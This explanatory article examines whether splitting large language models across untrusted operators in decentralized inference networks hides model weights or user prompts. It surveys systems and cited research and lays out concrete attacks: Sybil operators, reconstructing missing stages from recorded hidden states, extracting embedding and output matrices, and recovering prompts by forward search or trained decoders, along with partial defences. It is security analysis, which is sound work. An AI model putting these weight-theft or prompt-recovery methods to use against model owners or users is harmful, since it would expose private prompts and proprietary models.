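# Splitting AI models across untrusted operators in decentralized inference networks: what it hides and what it exposes

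## What is a decentralized inference network, and what is it meant to keep secret?

A decentralized inference network is a set of computers that jointly run one large AI model and answer requests to it. ("Inference" means running a model after it has been trained.) The computers belong to people and organisations who need not know one another, so no single company has to run the service. *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes the participants as "independently operated and mutually untrusted".

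People build decentralized inference networks mainly because large models don't fit in the memory of one ordinary graphics card. BLOOM, a public language model from 2022, has 176 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 352 gigabytes, and a modest gaming graphics card has 8. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) calculates that forty-four such cards can hold BLOOM, or twenty-two if the software rounds each weight to one byte. Few people own that many cards, but a group of strangers can each lend one. A person who controls a machine in the network is called an operator, and the part of the weights on that machine is called a shard.

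Some projects claim that the model's weights, the users' prompts, or both stay secret because no operator has the whole model. Whether that is true depends on what each machine must store and process to do its part.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Suppose a user types "A cat sat" for the model to continue. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,880 entries. The model has an embedding for each entry, which is a list of numbers (14,336 of them in BLOOM). The software looks up the embeddings for "A", "cat" and "sat", and after that the model works only with lists of numbers.

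The lists pass through a stack of layers (70 in BLOOM). Each layer, also called a block, has its own weights and works in two steps. The attention step computes three more lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and mixes in more of an earlier token's value where the match is good. This is how the numbers for "sat" come to include information about the cat. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. In its simplest form, this network is two large weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The result is a new list of 14,336 numbers per token, called the hidden state, which is the input to the next layer.

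After layer 70, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks an entry, such as "on", appends it to the text and starts again at the first layer. Every new token requires a full pass through all the layers, as Hakim and Hasan (2025) explain in *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*.

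The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from pass to pass, so a machine stores them in an attention cache instead of recomputing them. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) report that this cache takes up 9.6 gigabytes for a single text of 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3.

Hidden states, by contrast, are small enough for a home connection to carry (about 29 kilobytes per token in BLOOM), so it is practical to split the model between two layers and put the pieces on different continents. But the machine that runs a layer needs that layer's weights and the incoming hidden states in readable form, unless it uses special cryptography or trusted hardware (a processor that isolates the computation from the machine's owner). Encrypting the connection between machines does not remove this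 need.

### The same prompt through Petals

Petals, the system that Borzunov and colleagues built, splits a model by layers. Each server, their word for a contributing machine, holds several consecutive ones. The user's own program is the client. Servers announce which layers they hold, and how fast they run them, in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants maintain jointly without a central host. "A cat sat" then takes the following route:

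1. The client reads the directory, measures the delay to candidate servers and picks the chain that covers all the layers in the least time.
2. It looks up the embeddings itself. The embedding table is the only part of the model that the client keeps: 3.6 billion weights for BLOOM, less than 3 percent of the total.
3. It sends the embeddings to the first server, which runs its layers, adds the keys and values to its attention cache and passes the hidden states on.
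4. The last server returns its hidden states to the client, which computes the probabilities and picks the next token.
5. The client sends the embedding of that token down the same chain, and repeats this until the text is complete.

Volunteers switch their machines off without warning, so the client also keeps a copy of the inputs to each stage (the run of layers on one server). If a server disconnects, the client sends this copy to another server with the same layers, which uses it to rebuild the lost cache. In practice, each server sends its output both to the next server and back to the client. That is harmless with a public model, and Borzunov and colleagues advertise access to the hidden states as a benefit for researchers. With a secret model it would be a leak, because every user would get matching samples of each stage's inputs and outputs.

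A new server chooses its own layers by looking up which ones currently have the least capacity. It checks from time to time whether it would be more useful serving different layers, so one machine can hold quite different parts of the model over time.

Borzunov and colleagues measured 0.83 tokens per second for BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America that belonged to individuals and university labs. Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, generated 2.29 tokens per second on three test servers, and 1.57 when the team simulated a slower connection with a delay of a tenth of a second. These speeds are slow, but someone with a single graphics card would otherwise have to move the weights in and out of its memory for every token, which limits BLOOM to at most 0.18 tokens per second.

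Borzunov and colleagues, who designed Petals, warn in their 2022 paper that whoever serves the first layers can recover the user's tokens from the inputs those layers receive. These inputs are embeddings from a fixed public table, so the operator can look up which token each one represents. They advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up their own closed network. In an older README, the Petals team wrote, "Please do not use the public swarm to process sensitive data," and added that other participants could also recover the model's outputs or tamper with them.

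Borzunov and colleagues had more proposals than working defences against tampering. In 2022 they suggested that each server deposit a pledge, which it would lose to anyone who proved one of its outputs wrong. In their 2023 paper they instead proposed validators that send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban the servers that fail. They also recommended that cautious clients run the same request through several separate chains of servers and compare the results. They conceded that wrong answers could still get past the validators.

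### Which networks split models in 2026

Development of Petals appears dormant. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code last changed on 7 September 2024 and the last release was a year before that, although nobody has formally archived the project. Some of the servers may well still be running, and later projects have built on the design.

One of them, *Shard*, the engine of the crypto project c0mpute, is far faster than Petals was. In June 2026 it served GLM-5.2, a public model with 744 billion weights, at about 30 tokens per second. Six graphics cards scattered across the United States held 13 layers each, and a seventh machine coordinated them. Without its speedup techniques, the system had produced 1.87 tokens per second. Shard has a small model guess several tokens ahead, has the large model check those guesses in one trip down the chain, and runs many such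 trips at once. Letting strangers join is still on c0mpute's roadmap, so Shard is still a speed demonstration rather than an open network.

SwarmLLM, which is in alpha, has a public network that new installations join automatically. In September 2026, its developers reported serving a model of 14 billion weights from three machines on two continents. The system in *Parallax* (2025), from the company Gradient Network, also splits models by layers. Its developers tested it on volunteers' machines with public models of up to tens of billions of weights. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) credits this system with cutting the longest response times by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with similar systems.

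Block's *Mesh LLM* runs a model on one machine whenever it fits, and otherwise splits it across several. It splits ordinary models by layer and mixture-of-experts models by expert. The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The kind of split strongly affects how much of a model each operator holds.

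Many projects described as decentralized inference send each job whole to one machine instead of splitting the model across several. Delphi Digital's *Decentralized Inference* (2026), a survey by a crypto research firm, puts io.net, Akash, Render and Nosana in this group, as markets for whole graphics cards or for machines that each run a whole model. Darkbloom also runs a complete model on each contributor's Mac. An operator in such a network has all the weights on their machine, so any secrecy has to come from trusted hardware.

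### Secret weights, secret prompts, correct answers

Advertising for these networks tends to conflate three aims that protect different people. Keeping the weights secret protects the model's owner from operators and users. Keeping prompts and replies secret protects users from operators. Ensuring correct computation protects users from operators who secretly run a cheaper model or alter the output.

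c0mpute's README has a compact example of the muddle. Under the heading "Private" stands the statement that no node holds the whole model, which is about weights and says nothing of what a node reads. c0mpute does go on to admit, to its credit, that a node sees the hidden states it processes and that these can leak some of a user's tokens. Delphi Digital is harsher about the whole genre: "'No node holds the model' was never a privacy property." That seems right as far as prompts go. Whether it holds for weights is a separate matter, and a less settled one.

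The aims can also conflict. A client that sends its request down two separate chains to catch cheating shows the prompt to twice as many operators. SwarmLLM offers an optional mode in which the user's own machine runs the first and last shards so that, its developers say, no remote machine sees the plain text. But this mode also gives two pieces of the model to every user who turns it on. That doesn't matter for a public model, but the owner of a secret model would be giving away part of it to protect the customer.

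A lot of work on splitting models has none of these aims. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), exo, EdgeShard and similar systems that spread a model over several devices were built for throughput, and privacy was not a primary design goal.

### When the weights are worth hiding

The models in all the runs above are open-weight, so anyone can download them. To serve part of Llama 3.1 on Petals, an operator asks Meta for access, downloads the weights from a public website and loads some of the layers. The same operator could download the rest. Borzunov and colleagues argue that Petals does little harm because every model it serves is already openly available. The weights of such models aren't secret, so the fact that nobody has stolen BLOOM from a Petals network is no evidence that splitting protects weights.

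A user's prompts may be confidential whether or not the model is public. For example, 0G Labs (2026) promised that not even the hardware operator could see users' prompts to GLM-5, a model freely available under the MIT licence. The promise was meaningful, although it did not apply to the model's weights.

Keeping weights secret matters when they are proprietary, meaning the owner has not released them. A laboratory might want to rent cheap computing capacity from strangers to run a model it sells. A firm might have trained a public model further on its own data and want to keep the result private. Or a network might train its own model and plan to pay participants from the revenue, a plan that fails if anyone can run the model elsewhere for free. In each case, one complete leak is enough to defeat the purpose of secrecy, because anyone who has all the weights and knows the architecture can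 run the model indefinitely, and the owner cannot recall the copies.

### Who might be attacking

The mildest attacker is a single operator who runs the software as intended but copies the model shard, the incoming and outgoing hidden states, and the attention cache. Cryptographers call such a party "honest but curious". Other participants can't detect this copying, so a network has to assume that any operator may be doing it.

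Colluding operators pool what they hold. Two neighbours in a chain together have a longer run of layers than either has alone, and a group that covers every stage has the whole model. But colluders have to find and trust one another, which offers some protection when the operators are, for example, competing companies that could lose contracts.

Splitting a model across operators gives little protection in a permissionless network, which anyone can join without proving who they are, because one party can pose as many operators. This is called a Sybil attack. The attacker needs no accomplices, only machines, and not necessarily many. In tests by Borzunov and colleagues, the one-byte version of BLOOM, which would occupy twenty-two gaming cards, ran on three data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each. The number of machines in a network is therefore a poor guide to the number of people running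 them.

Besides recording data, any of these attackers may return false results. They can also open a client and send prompts they choose, which costs little and gives them known inputs to compare with what their machines record.

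## What does one operator hold when a model is split by layer, by matrix or by expert?

What an operator can copy depends on how the software splits the model. Engineers use three main methods. Layer splitting, or pipeline parallelism, gives each operator whole consecutive layers. Matrix splitting, or tensor parallelism, gives each operator a slice of every weight matrix. Expert splitting gives each operator some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The methods differ somewhat in how many readable weights each operator gets, and much more in which hidden states it sees.

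### Whole layers

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, makes a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and 64 attention heads. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side within a layer, each with its own queries. Groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so a layer has only eight sets of these. Each head works with 128 numbers per token, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The feed-forward network has three matrices with an inner width of 28,672. Multiplying out these dimensions gives the size of one layer:

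| Part of the layer | Dimensions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| Keys and values | 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 16.8 million |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| Feed-forward network | 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 704.6 million |
| Normalisation (rescales the hidden state) | 2 × 8,192 | 0.02 million |
| Total | | 855.7 million |

Eighty layers contain 68.5 billion weights. The embedding matrix at the start and the output matrix at the end, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry, add about 1.05 billion each. That estimate uses the 128,256-entry vocabulary and two separate matrices that *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists for the 8-billion-weight model of the same family.

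If ten operators take eight layers each, one operator holds about 6.8 billion weights, or 9.7 percent of the model. At two bytes per weight, that is 13.7 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to one byte saves memory but doesn't protect them from theft, because the rounded model is about as accurate. On three language benchmarks, Borzunov and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.3 percent for BLOOM with one-byte weights and 70.1 percent with two-byte weights.

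Shards can also be much bigger than a tenth of the model. A Petals server normally loads as many layers as fit in its memory. When Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B at half a byte per weight, three 16-gigabyte cards were enough, so each card held roughly a third of the model. An owner who wants small shards has to limit the number of layers per server and accept a slower service. The same team ran BLOOM on three data-centre cards, first as three servers and then as twelve virtual ones, most of which held seven of the 70 layers. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from 1.66 to 1.23 tokens per second with three servers, and from 1.24 to 0.57 with twelve.

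In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) write stage i of the chain as Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ), where X₀ is the model's input, Xᵢ is the hidden state that leaves stage i, and θᵢ is that stage's weights. The operator of stage i holds θᵢ, receives Xᵢ₋₁ and sends on Xᵢ for every token of every request routed through that stage. They can also record all the hidden states between their own layers, and may be able to recover the user's text from these states.

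A lone operator learns much less about the rest of the model. The shard reveals the width and type of layer, and a public directory like the one in Petals shows the number of layers and which servers hold them. But an operator holding stage 3 cannot calculate stage 4's weights from their own, and they see only the input to stage 4, never its output.

### Both sides of a missing stage

That changes if the same party also runs stage 5. In the ten-way split of Llama 3 70B, stage 3 covers layers 17 to 24 and stage 5 covers layers 33 to 40. The party's first machine sends X₃ into the gap, and its second machine receives X₄ from it. Every token therefore yields an exact example of what the missing stage does, with 8,192 numbers going in and 8,192 coming out. (The output also depends on earlier tokens in the same text, but the attacker has the inputs for those as well.)

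At 30 tokens per second, the speed Shard reached with a different model, one day of traffic produces 2.6 million such examples, which take up about 85 gigabytes. An attacker could use them to train a replacement for layers 25 to 32.

An attacker who holds every other stage sees the input and output of almost every stage it doesn't hold. If a model is split into ten equal stages, an attacker with stages 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 has half of the layers and sees the inputs and outputs of stages 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the last server returns its hidden states to the client, as in Petals, the attacker can also get the output of stage 10 by running a client. In Petals, the attacker would not need to run any servers to see these inputs and outputs, since clients receive every stage's output.

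The two halves of an example have to come from the same request. In a network with many replicas, a stranger's prompt may pass through one of the attacker's machines and miss the other. In Petals, the client picks the chain, so an attacker can act as a client and route its own prompts through its own servers. *Model Agnostic Hybrid Sharding for Heterogeneous Distributed Inference* (Angione, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes Nesa, a blockchain-based network that also splits models by layer but has an orchestrator assemble the chain. An attacker there would have to wait until the orchestrator happened to put both of its machines in the same chain. However, the orchestrator is itself one of the available nodes, so it could belong to the attacker.

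### The first and last matrices

The embedding and output matrices contain only 3 percent of Llama 3 70B's weights, but the holder of the embedding matrix receives the prompt as tokens, and the holder of the output matrix computes the reply. If the user's machine holds both, as in Petals, every customer of a secret model gets 2.1 billion of its weights. If the first and last operators hold them instead, customers get no weights, but those two operators can read the conversation. The model's owner could also run a gateway that holds both matrices and passes only hidden states to the operators.

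Even a gateway probably wouldn't keep the embedding matrix secret for long. Llama 3 handles word order inside the attention step, so a given token always enters the first layer as the same 8,192 numbers. The first operator could open a customer account, send prompts that together cover the whole vocabulary, and record the numbers that arrive for each token. With 2,048 tokens per prompt, that takes about 63 prompts.

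The output matrix is exposed too if the service returns scores for the whole vocabulary. The scores are the product of this matrix and the hidden states, so the last operator can recover the matrix by solving linear equations, given 8,192 sufficiently varied hidden states and their scores. Outsiders can sometimes extract such a matrix with less access. Long and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others that extracted projection layers, which are matrices of this kind, with limited queries to a model's public interface.

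The first operator also receives each new token, which returns to the start of the chain to generate the next one. If they can identify the tokens, they can match each hidden state they send with the token the other nine stages produce from it. One token carries far less information than a hidden state's 8,192 numbers, but the operator still sees both the input and the output of the part of the model they don't hold.

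### A slice of every matrix

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, introduced the usual way of splitting the matrices themselves. Take a simple feed-forward network with two matrices, A and B, and a nonlinear function called GeLU between them. With eight machines, the computation runs as follows:

1. Every machine starts with the complete hidden state X.
2. Each machine holds some of the columns of A. It multiplies X by them and applies the function, which gives Yᵢ = GeLU(XAᵢ).
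3. Each machine also holds the matching rows of B. It computes Zᵢ = YᵢBᵢ, a list of full length that is still only part of the answer.
4. The machines exchange these partial results and add them up, so that all eight end up with the complete Z = Z₁ + … + Z₈. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.

Shoeybi and colleagues also considered cutting A by rows, so that each machine would need only part of X at the start. But applying GeLU to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each term and then adding, so the machines would have to stop for an extra exchange before applying the function. They chose columns to avoid that delay, not for secrecy.

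The attention step splits by heads. In an eight-way split of Llama 3 70B, each operator gets 8 of the 64 heads, one of the eight sets of keys and values, and 3,584 of the 28,672 inner units of every feed-forward network. Each also holds all of the small normalisation weights and, in Shoeybi and colleagues' scheme, an eighth of the vocabulary in the embedding and output matrices. Each operator holds 8.8 billion weights in total, or 12.5 percent of the model.

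This shard is less useful than eight complete layers, since its holder cannot run even one layer with it. But the operator sees the complete input and output of every attention step and every feed-forward network, 160 times per token, and can subtract their own partial result from the total to get the exact combined contribution of the other seven operators. In the all-reduce that *SiFAR* (2026) describes, each graphics processor fetches the partial results of all its peers and adds them up itself, so the operator would get each of the other slices' outputs separately. When a model is split by layer, an attacker has to control the right pair of machines to see what enters and leaves a run of eight missing layers. With matrix splitting, one machine is enough to see this for every missing piece, and each piece is only a small part of one layer. Matrix splitting therefore looks like a poor way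 to protect weights from operators who keep records.

### Why public networks split by layer

Public networks mostly avoid matrix splitting because it is too slow over the internet. *SiFAR* counts two all-reduces per layer, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward network. An 80-layer model therefore needs 160 per token, and each must finish before the next can start. If each takes 50 milliseconds, the machines spend 8 seconds per token waiting for one another. Splitting the model by layer into a chain of ten stages requires nine handovers between operators, plus one trip from the client and one back, which takes 0.55 seconds per token at the same delay.

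The amount of data also differs, as *Parallax* points out. In a layer split of Llama 3 70B, an operator receives one list of 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 kilobytes. If eight operators in a matrix split send their partial results directly to one another, each receives seven such lists 160 times per token, or about 18 megabytes. Some all-reduce methods move less data, but they need more steps in sequence, which is a serious drawback on a slow network.

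Meta reports delays of up to tens of microseconds across its training cluster. At 30 microseconds each, 160 exchanges inside a data centre would take only about 5 milliseconds in total. Even so, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that the split with the heaviest traffic usually has to stay inside one server. Meta trained its model of 405 billion weights with an eight-way matrix split, matching the eight graphics processors in each server, combined with a 16-way layer split. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) also treats matrix splitting as confined in practice to single machines and tightly coupled clusters. It presents BloomBee, a system that splits by layer, but BloomBee's developers still aim it at offline jobs, where nobody is waiting for the next word.

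An operator with several cards may well split each matrix among them. This hides nothing from the operator, who controls all the cards and can put the slices back together.

### Some of the experts

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions of a model that can be split by expert. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights in 61 layers and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers. The first three layers have no experts. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, from which a component called the router picks eight for each token. Each expert has three matrices and an inner width of 2,048, which gives 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million. The 14,848 routed experts contain 654 billion weights, more than 97 percent of the model.

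Suppose 256 operators each take one routed expert from each of the 58 layers. Each operator then holds about 2.6 billion weights, or 0.4 percent of the model. In any one layer, an operator receives an average of 8 out of every 256 tokens, or 3.1 percent. But each token passes through all 58 layers, so if the routers chose evenly and independently of one another, 84 percent of tokens would reach a given operator at least once. Real routing is less regular, so this figure is only a guide.

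Each time the router sends a token to their expert, the operator sees the hidden state that enters the expert and the result that leaves it. The tokens they receive are also indirect evidence about the router's weights. They get no attention weights and no copies of the other experts.

The rest of the model consists of the attention weights, routers, shared experts, three ordinary layers, and embedding and output matrices. Together they have about 17 billion weights, or 2.5 percent of the model. At two bytes each, these take up 34 gigabytes and fit on one large data-centre card, so the simplest design gives them all to a single coordinator. The router in each layer has only 1.8 million weights, made up of one list of 7,168 numbers per expert to compare with the hidden state, but it needs the complete hidden state of every token to choose experts. The coordinator sends each hidden state to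 eight operators and gets eight results back. It therefore sees the inputs and outputs of every expert in the model, though it holds readable copies of only 2.5 percent of the weights. An owner who adopted this split would have to run the coordinator personally or trust whoever did.

DeepSeek's own service has no such central machine. For generating text, its technical report describes units of 320 graphics processors, in which each processor hosts one expert per layer and also does part of the attention computation. That suits a company that owns all 320, but if strangers ran the processors, every operator would hold some attention weights along with its experts.

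Expert splitting is not much better suited to the internet than matrix splitting. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe two exchanges per layer, one to send tokens to the experts and one to return the results. They calculate that even links of 50 gigabytes per second would limit each user to 67 tokens per second. At 50 milliseconds each, the 116 exchanges across the 58 layers with routed experts would take 5.8 seconds per token.

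### The three splits compared

| | Layer splitting | Matrix splitting | Expert splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Llama 3 70B, ten operators | Llama 3 70B, eight operators | DeepSeek-V3, 256 operators and a coordinator |
| Readable weights | Eight complete layers: 6.8 billion (9.7%) | An eighth of every large matrix: 8.8 billion (12.5%) | Operator: 58 experts, 2.6 billion (0.4%). Coordinator: 17 billion (2.5%) |
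| Hidden states in view | Those entering, leaving and inside the operator's own layers | The complete hidden state throughout the model | Operator: about 3.1% of tokens in any one layer. Coordinator: all tokens in all layers |
| Who sees both sides of a missing part | A party that runs the stages before and after it | Every operator | The coordinator |
| Who holds the embedding and output matrices | The user, the first and last operators, or the owner's gateway | Every operator, an eighth each | The coordinator |
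| Waiting time per token at 50 milliseconds per exchange | 0.55 seconds | 8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

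## Can an operator read users' prompts from the hidden states it processes?

An operator usually can. If the model's weights are public, any operator in the chain can recover nearly every prompt word for word, even one who runs only the middle layers. If the weights are secret, most operators have to train a decoder first, which tends to recover less. The reply is exposed too, because each new token goes back through the same machines.

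### Guessing the prompt one token at a time

Suppose an operator runs layers 17 to 24 of Llama 3 70B and receives three hidden states, which belong to "A cat sat". The operator has downloaded layers 1 to 16 as well. Running those layers backwards isn't practical, but the operator can guess forwards:

1. Run every entry in the vocabulary, on its own, through layers 1 to 16.
2. Compare the results with the first hidden state received. The entry "A" gives the closest match, so the first token is "A".
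3. Run "A" followed by every possible second token through the same layers, and compare the results with the second hidden state. "A cat" matches.
4. Carry on in the same way to the end of the text.

The attack works because attention in these models doesn't cover later tokens, so each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore identify the tokens one at a time, in order. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token prompts, but this search needs at most 6.4 million guesses.

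Thomas, Zahran and colleagues reported in *Hidden No More* (2025) that the attack recovers prompts almost perfectly, and they give the details in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the attacker accepts a near match instead of an exact one. The attacker also uses a language model to rank the likely next tokens and tries those first. This ordering cut the average to about 100 guesses per token, and the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

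The team tested 1,000 passages of web text, each up to 50 tokens long, on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They took hidden states from six depths between layer 1 and layer 26. For Gemma, they recovered every prompt exactly at every depth. For Llama, they recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9 percent at layer 21 and 99.7 percent at layer 26. A few trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. The rare errors came mostly from the ranking shortcut, which sometimes produced a wrong token close enough to be accepted, typically near a line break or a hyphen.

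So when the weights are public, putting an operator in the middle of the chain does not protect users' prompts from it. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), on inverting the internal states of language models, makes the same point in its title. There is also some theoretical support. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts always produce different hidden states.

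An operator who joins a conversation partway through may still be able to read the start, because a replacement server in Petals receives the inputs for the whole text so far. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work, KV-Cloak, which found that the prompt can also be recovered from the attention cache of a single layer.

### Shuffled and noisy hidden states

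Several schemes shuffle the hidden states before an operator sees them. *PermLLM* (2024) does this for the nonlinear steps, "at a negligible privacy cost", though it lists the security assumption behind the shuffling as its main limitation. STIP also shuffles the weights to match, so the operator can compute directly on the shuffled numbers. Dria's *towards feasible private distributed llm inference* recommends STIP for decentralized networks. These schemes rely on the huge number of possible shuffles, since even one list of 4,096 numbers has 4,096! orderings.

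Thomas and colleagues sort the numbers in the observed hidden state and in each candidate, then compare the sorted lists, so they don't need to undo the shuffle. If the tokens are also out of order, they compare each candidate with every hidden state they haven't yet matched. They can identify the first token's hidden state because it is the only one that depends on no other token. With both shuffles applied, they perfectly recovered at least 99.0 percent of Gemma's prompts and at least 97.6 percent of Llama's at every depth.

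STIP has an even simpler weakness when the model is public. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) point out in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that an attacker can work out the shuffle by comparing the shuffled weights with the published ones. They still describe PermLLM as secure for public models, which is hard to reconcile with what Thomas and colleagues found.

Thomas and colleagues also tried to block their attack on Gemma by adding random noise to the embeddings, putting a random embedding in front of the prompt, or rounding the weights. The table gives the overlap between the recovered and original text at the most vulnerable depth, where 1 is a perfect match, and the modified model's score on a general benchmark relative to the unmodified model's.

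| Change | Overlap, hidden states in order | Overlap, shuffled both ways | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Weak noise | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Strong noise | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random embedding in front | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Noise alone barely protects the prompt, most of which stays readable even when the noise is strong enough to ruin the model. Combining weak noise with shuffling stopped the attack without hurting the model, but the paper warns that an improved attack might get through. Ordinary layer-split networks such as Petals don't shuffle, so the first column of overlaps applies to them.

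### Training a decoder

An attacker who lacks the lower layers can collect hidden states whose tokens they already know and train a decoder on these pairs. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* reports a small test of this on Mistral 7B, a 32-layer open-weight model. A simple network trained on about 880 pairs recovered 58.8 percent of tokens after two layers, 44.3 percent after four and 34.8 percent after eight. The test set had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about ten percentage points between runs. These recovery rates probably understate the risk, because the network decoded each hidden state separately, without using which words tend to occur together.

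A decoder can also speed up the forward search. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) combined the two on GPT-2, a small early language model with 124 million weights, which they split after layer six. They fitted a simple decoder on 32 public documents and used it to pick 32 candidates for each token. They then ran the candidates through the lower layers and kept the two best partial texts at each step.

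From hidden states alone, this recovered 94.20 percent of tokens but only 13.71 percent of whole documents. The token error rate mostly explains the low document figure. Each document had 32 tokens, so if errors were independent, about 15 percent of documents (0.942³²) would contain none. A document with two wrong words reveals almost as much as a perfect copy, so the token figure better measures the privacy risk. Splitting after layer three instead raised recovery to 97.39 percent of tokens and 43.13 percent of documents.

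How much an operator can recover depends heavily on the kind of text. Using a decoder without the search, Politis and Pappas recovered every token of some synthetic clinical notes, 64.94 percent of source code and 63.25 percent of Wikipedia text. The notes followed fixed templates, so the perfect score doesn't carry over to real medical records, but it suggests that formulaic documents are especially exposed.

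The defences tested gave only partial protection. Compressing each hidden state from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 still let an attacker who knew the compression method recover 19 to 69 percent of tokens, depending on the depth. Blending each hidden state with a secret decoy cut the recovery of whole documents to at most 1.48 percent, but the attacker still recovered 83 to 91 percent of tokens and roughly half to two-thirds of the names. The blending also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 27 to 32 percent.

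### What secret weights change

If a model is proprietary, the operator of stage 3 has no copy of stages 1 and 2 to search with. But it can usually become a customer, send prompts and record the resulting hidden states. A single 1,100-token prompt would supply as many pairs of tokens and hidden states as the Mistral experiment used for training and testing combined. The first operator doesn't need a decoder, because it can rebuild the embedding table and look up each token.

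*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives examples of what attackers can recover with a limited number of queries. With one of the higher limits, an attacker recovered nearly every word of a paragraph about a music video, with errors such as "directs" for "directed".

In principle, the attacker could even use the network to test guesses, by submitting "A", then "A cat", and so on as ordinary requests and comparing the hidden states that reach their own machine with the victim's. At 100 guesses per token, a 50-token prompt would take about 5,000 requests. That is few enough to be practical, though an owner who watches for unusual traffic might notice it.

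Many secret models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and light fine-tuning seems to do very little to hide prompts. In the GPT-2 experiment, the owner had fine-tuned the lower layers on private text. An attacker with only the original public layers recovered 94.20 percent of tokens, compared with 94.81 percent for an attacker with an exact copy of the fine-tuned layers. The result might differ for larger models or heavier fine-tuning.

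### Keeping the first layers on the user's device

The split-inference system tested on Mistral keeps the embedding and output matrices, the first two layers and the last two layers on the user's machine, while a cloud server runs the other 28 layers. The last layers need as much protection as the first because a server that can finish the computation can read the reply.

Going from two local layers to eight, which cut recovery from 58.8 to 34.8 percent in the decoder test, would slow the system only a little, so speed is not the main obstacle to running more layers locally. Each extra local layer added only about 3 milliseconds per token. The system produced about 8 tokens per second over a link with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, compared with 39 when the user's graphics card ran the whole model, and most of that loss came from the network.

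Memory is a bigger problem. In Llama 3 70B, eight layers at each end plus the two matrices take up about 32 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards have.

The defence also depends on the server not having the user's layers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* states this assumption and suggests that organisations fine-tune their local layers. The GPT-2 result gives reason to doubt that light fine-tuning would be enough. Without private layers, the defence does not protect users of a public model, because the operator can download the missing layers and run the full search. With a proprietary model, every customer would have to receive part of the weights, 22 percent in the Llama example, and an operator could get them by signing up as a customer.

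### Mixing hidden states

GELO, the scheme that Belikov and Fedotov designed, relies on trusted hardware and gives some of the matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics card. It works as follows:

1. The trusted processor gathers the hidden states of many tokens, preferably from several users, into a matrix H.
2. It draws a fresh secret matrix A and sends the card U = AH. Each row of U is a blend of all the hidden states in the batch.
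3. The card multiplies U by the public weights W and returns the result.
4. The trusted processor undoes the mixing: A⁻¹(AH)W = HW.

This is exact apart from rounding, but only works for plain matrix multiplication. Belikov and Fedotov apply it to the attention matrices and leave the rest of the model on trusted hardware. In Llama 3 70B, those matrices contain only 18 percent of a layer's weights, so the trusted machine would still hold most of the model.

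The mixing itself takes fairly little computation. In a test on one machine, it added 20 to 33 percent to the running time at most batch sizes, and 50 percent at the largest. Throughput fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second in a prototype that sent the work to separate worker processes, a drop the designers blame on unoptimised data transfer. Delays would be far worse across the internet, because each layer needs two round trips. At 50 milliseconds each way, an 80-layer model would spend roughly 15 seconds per token waiting.

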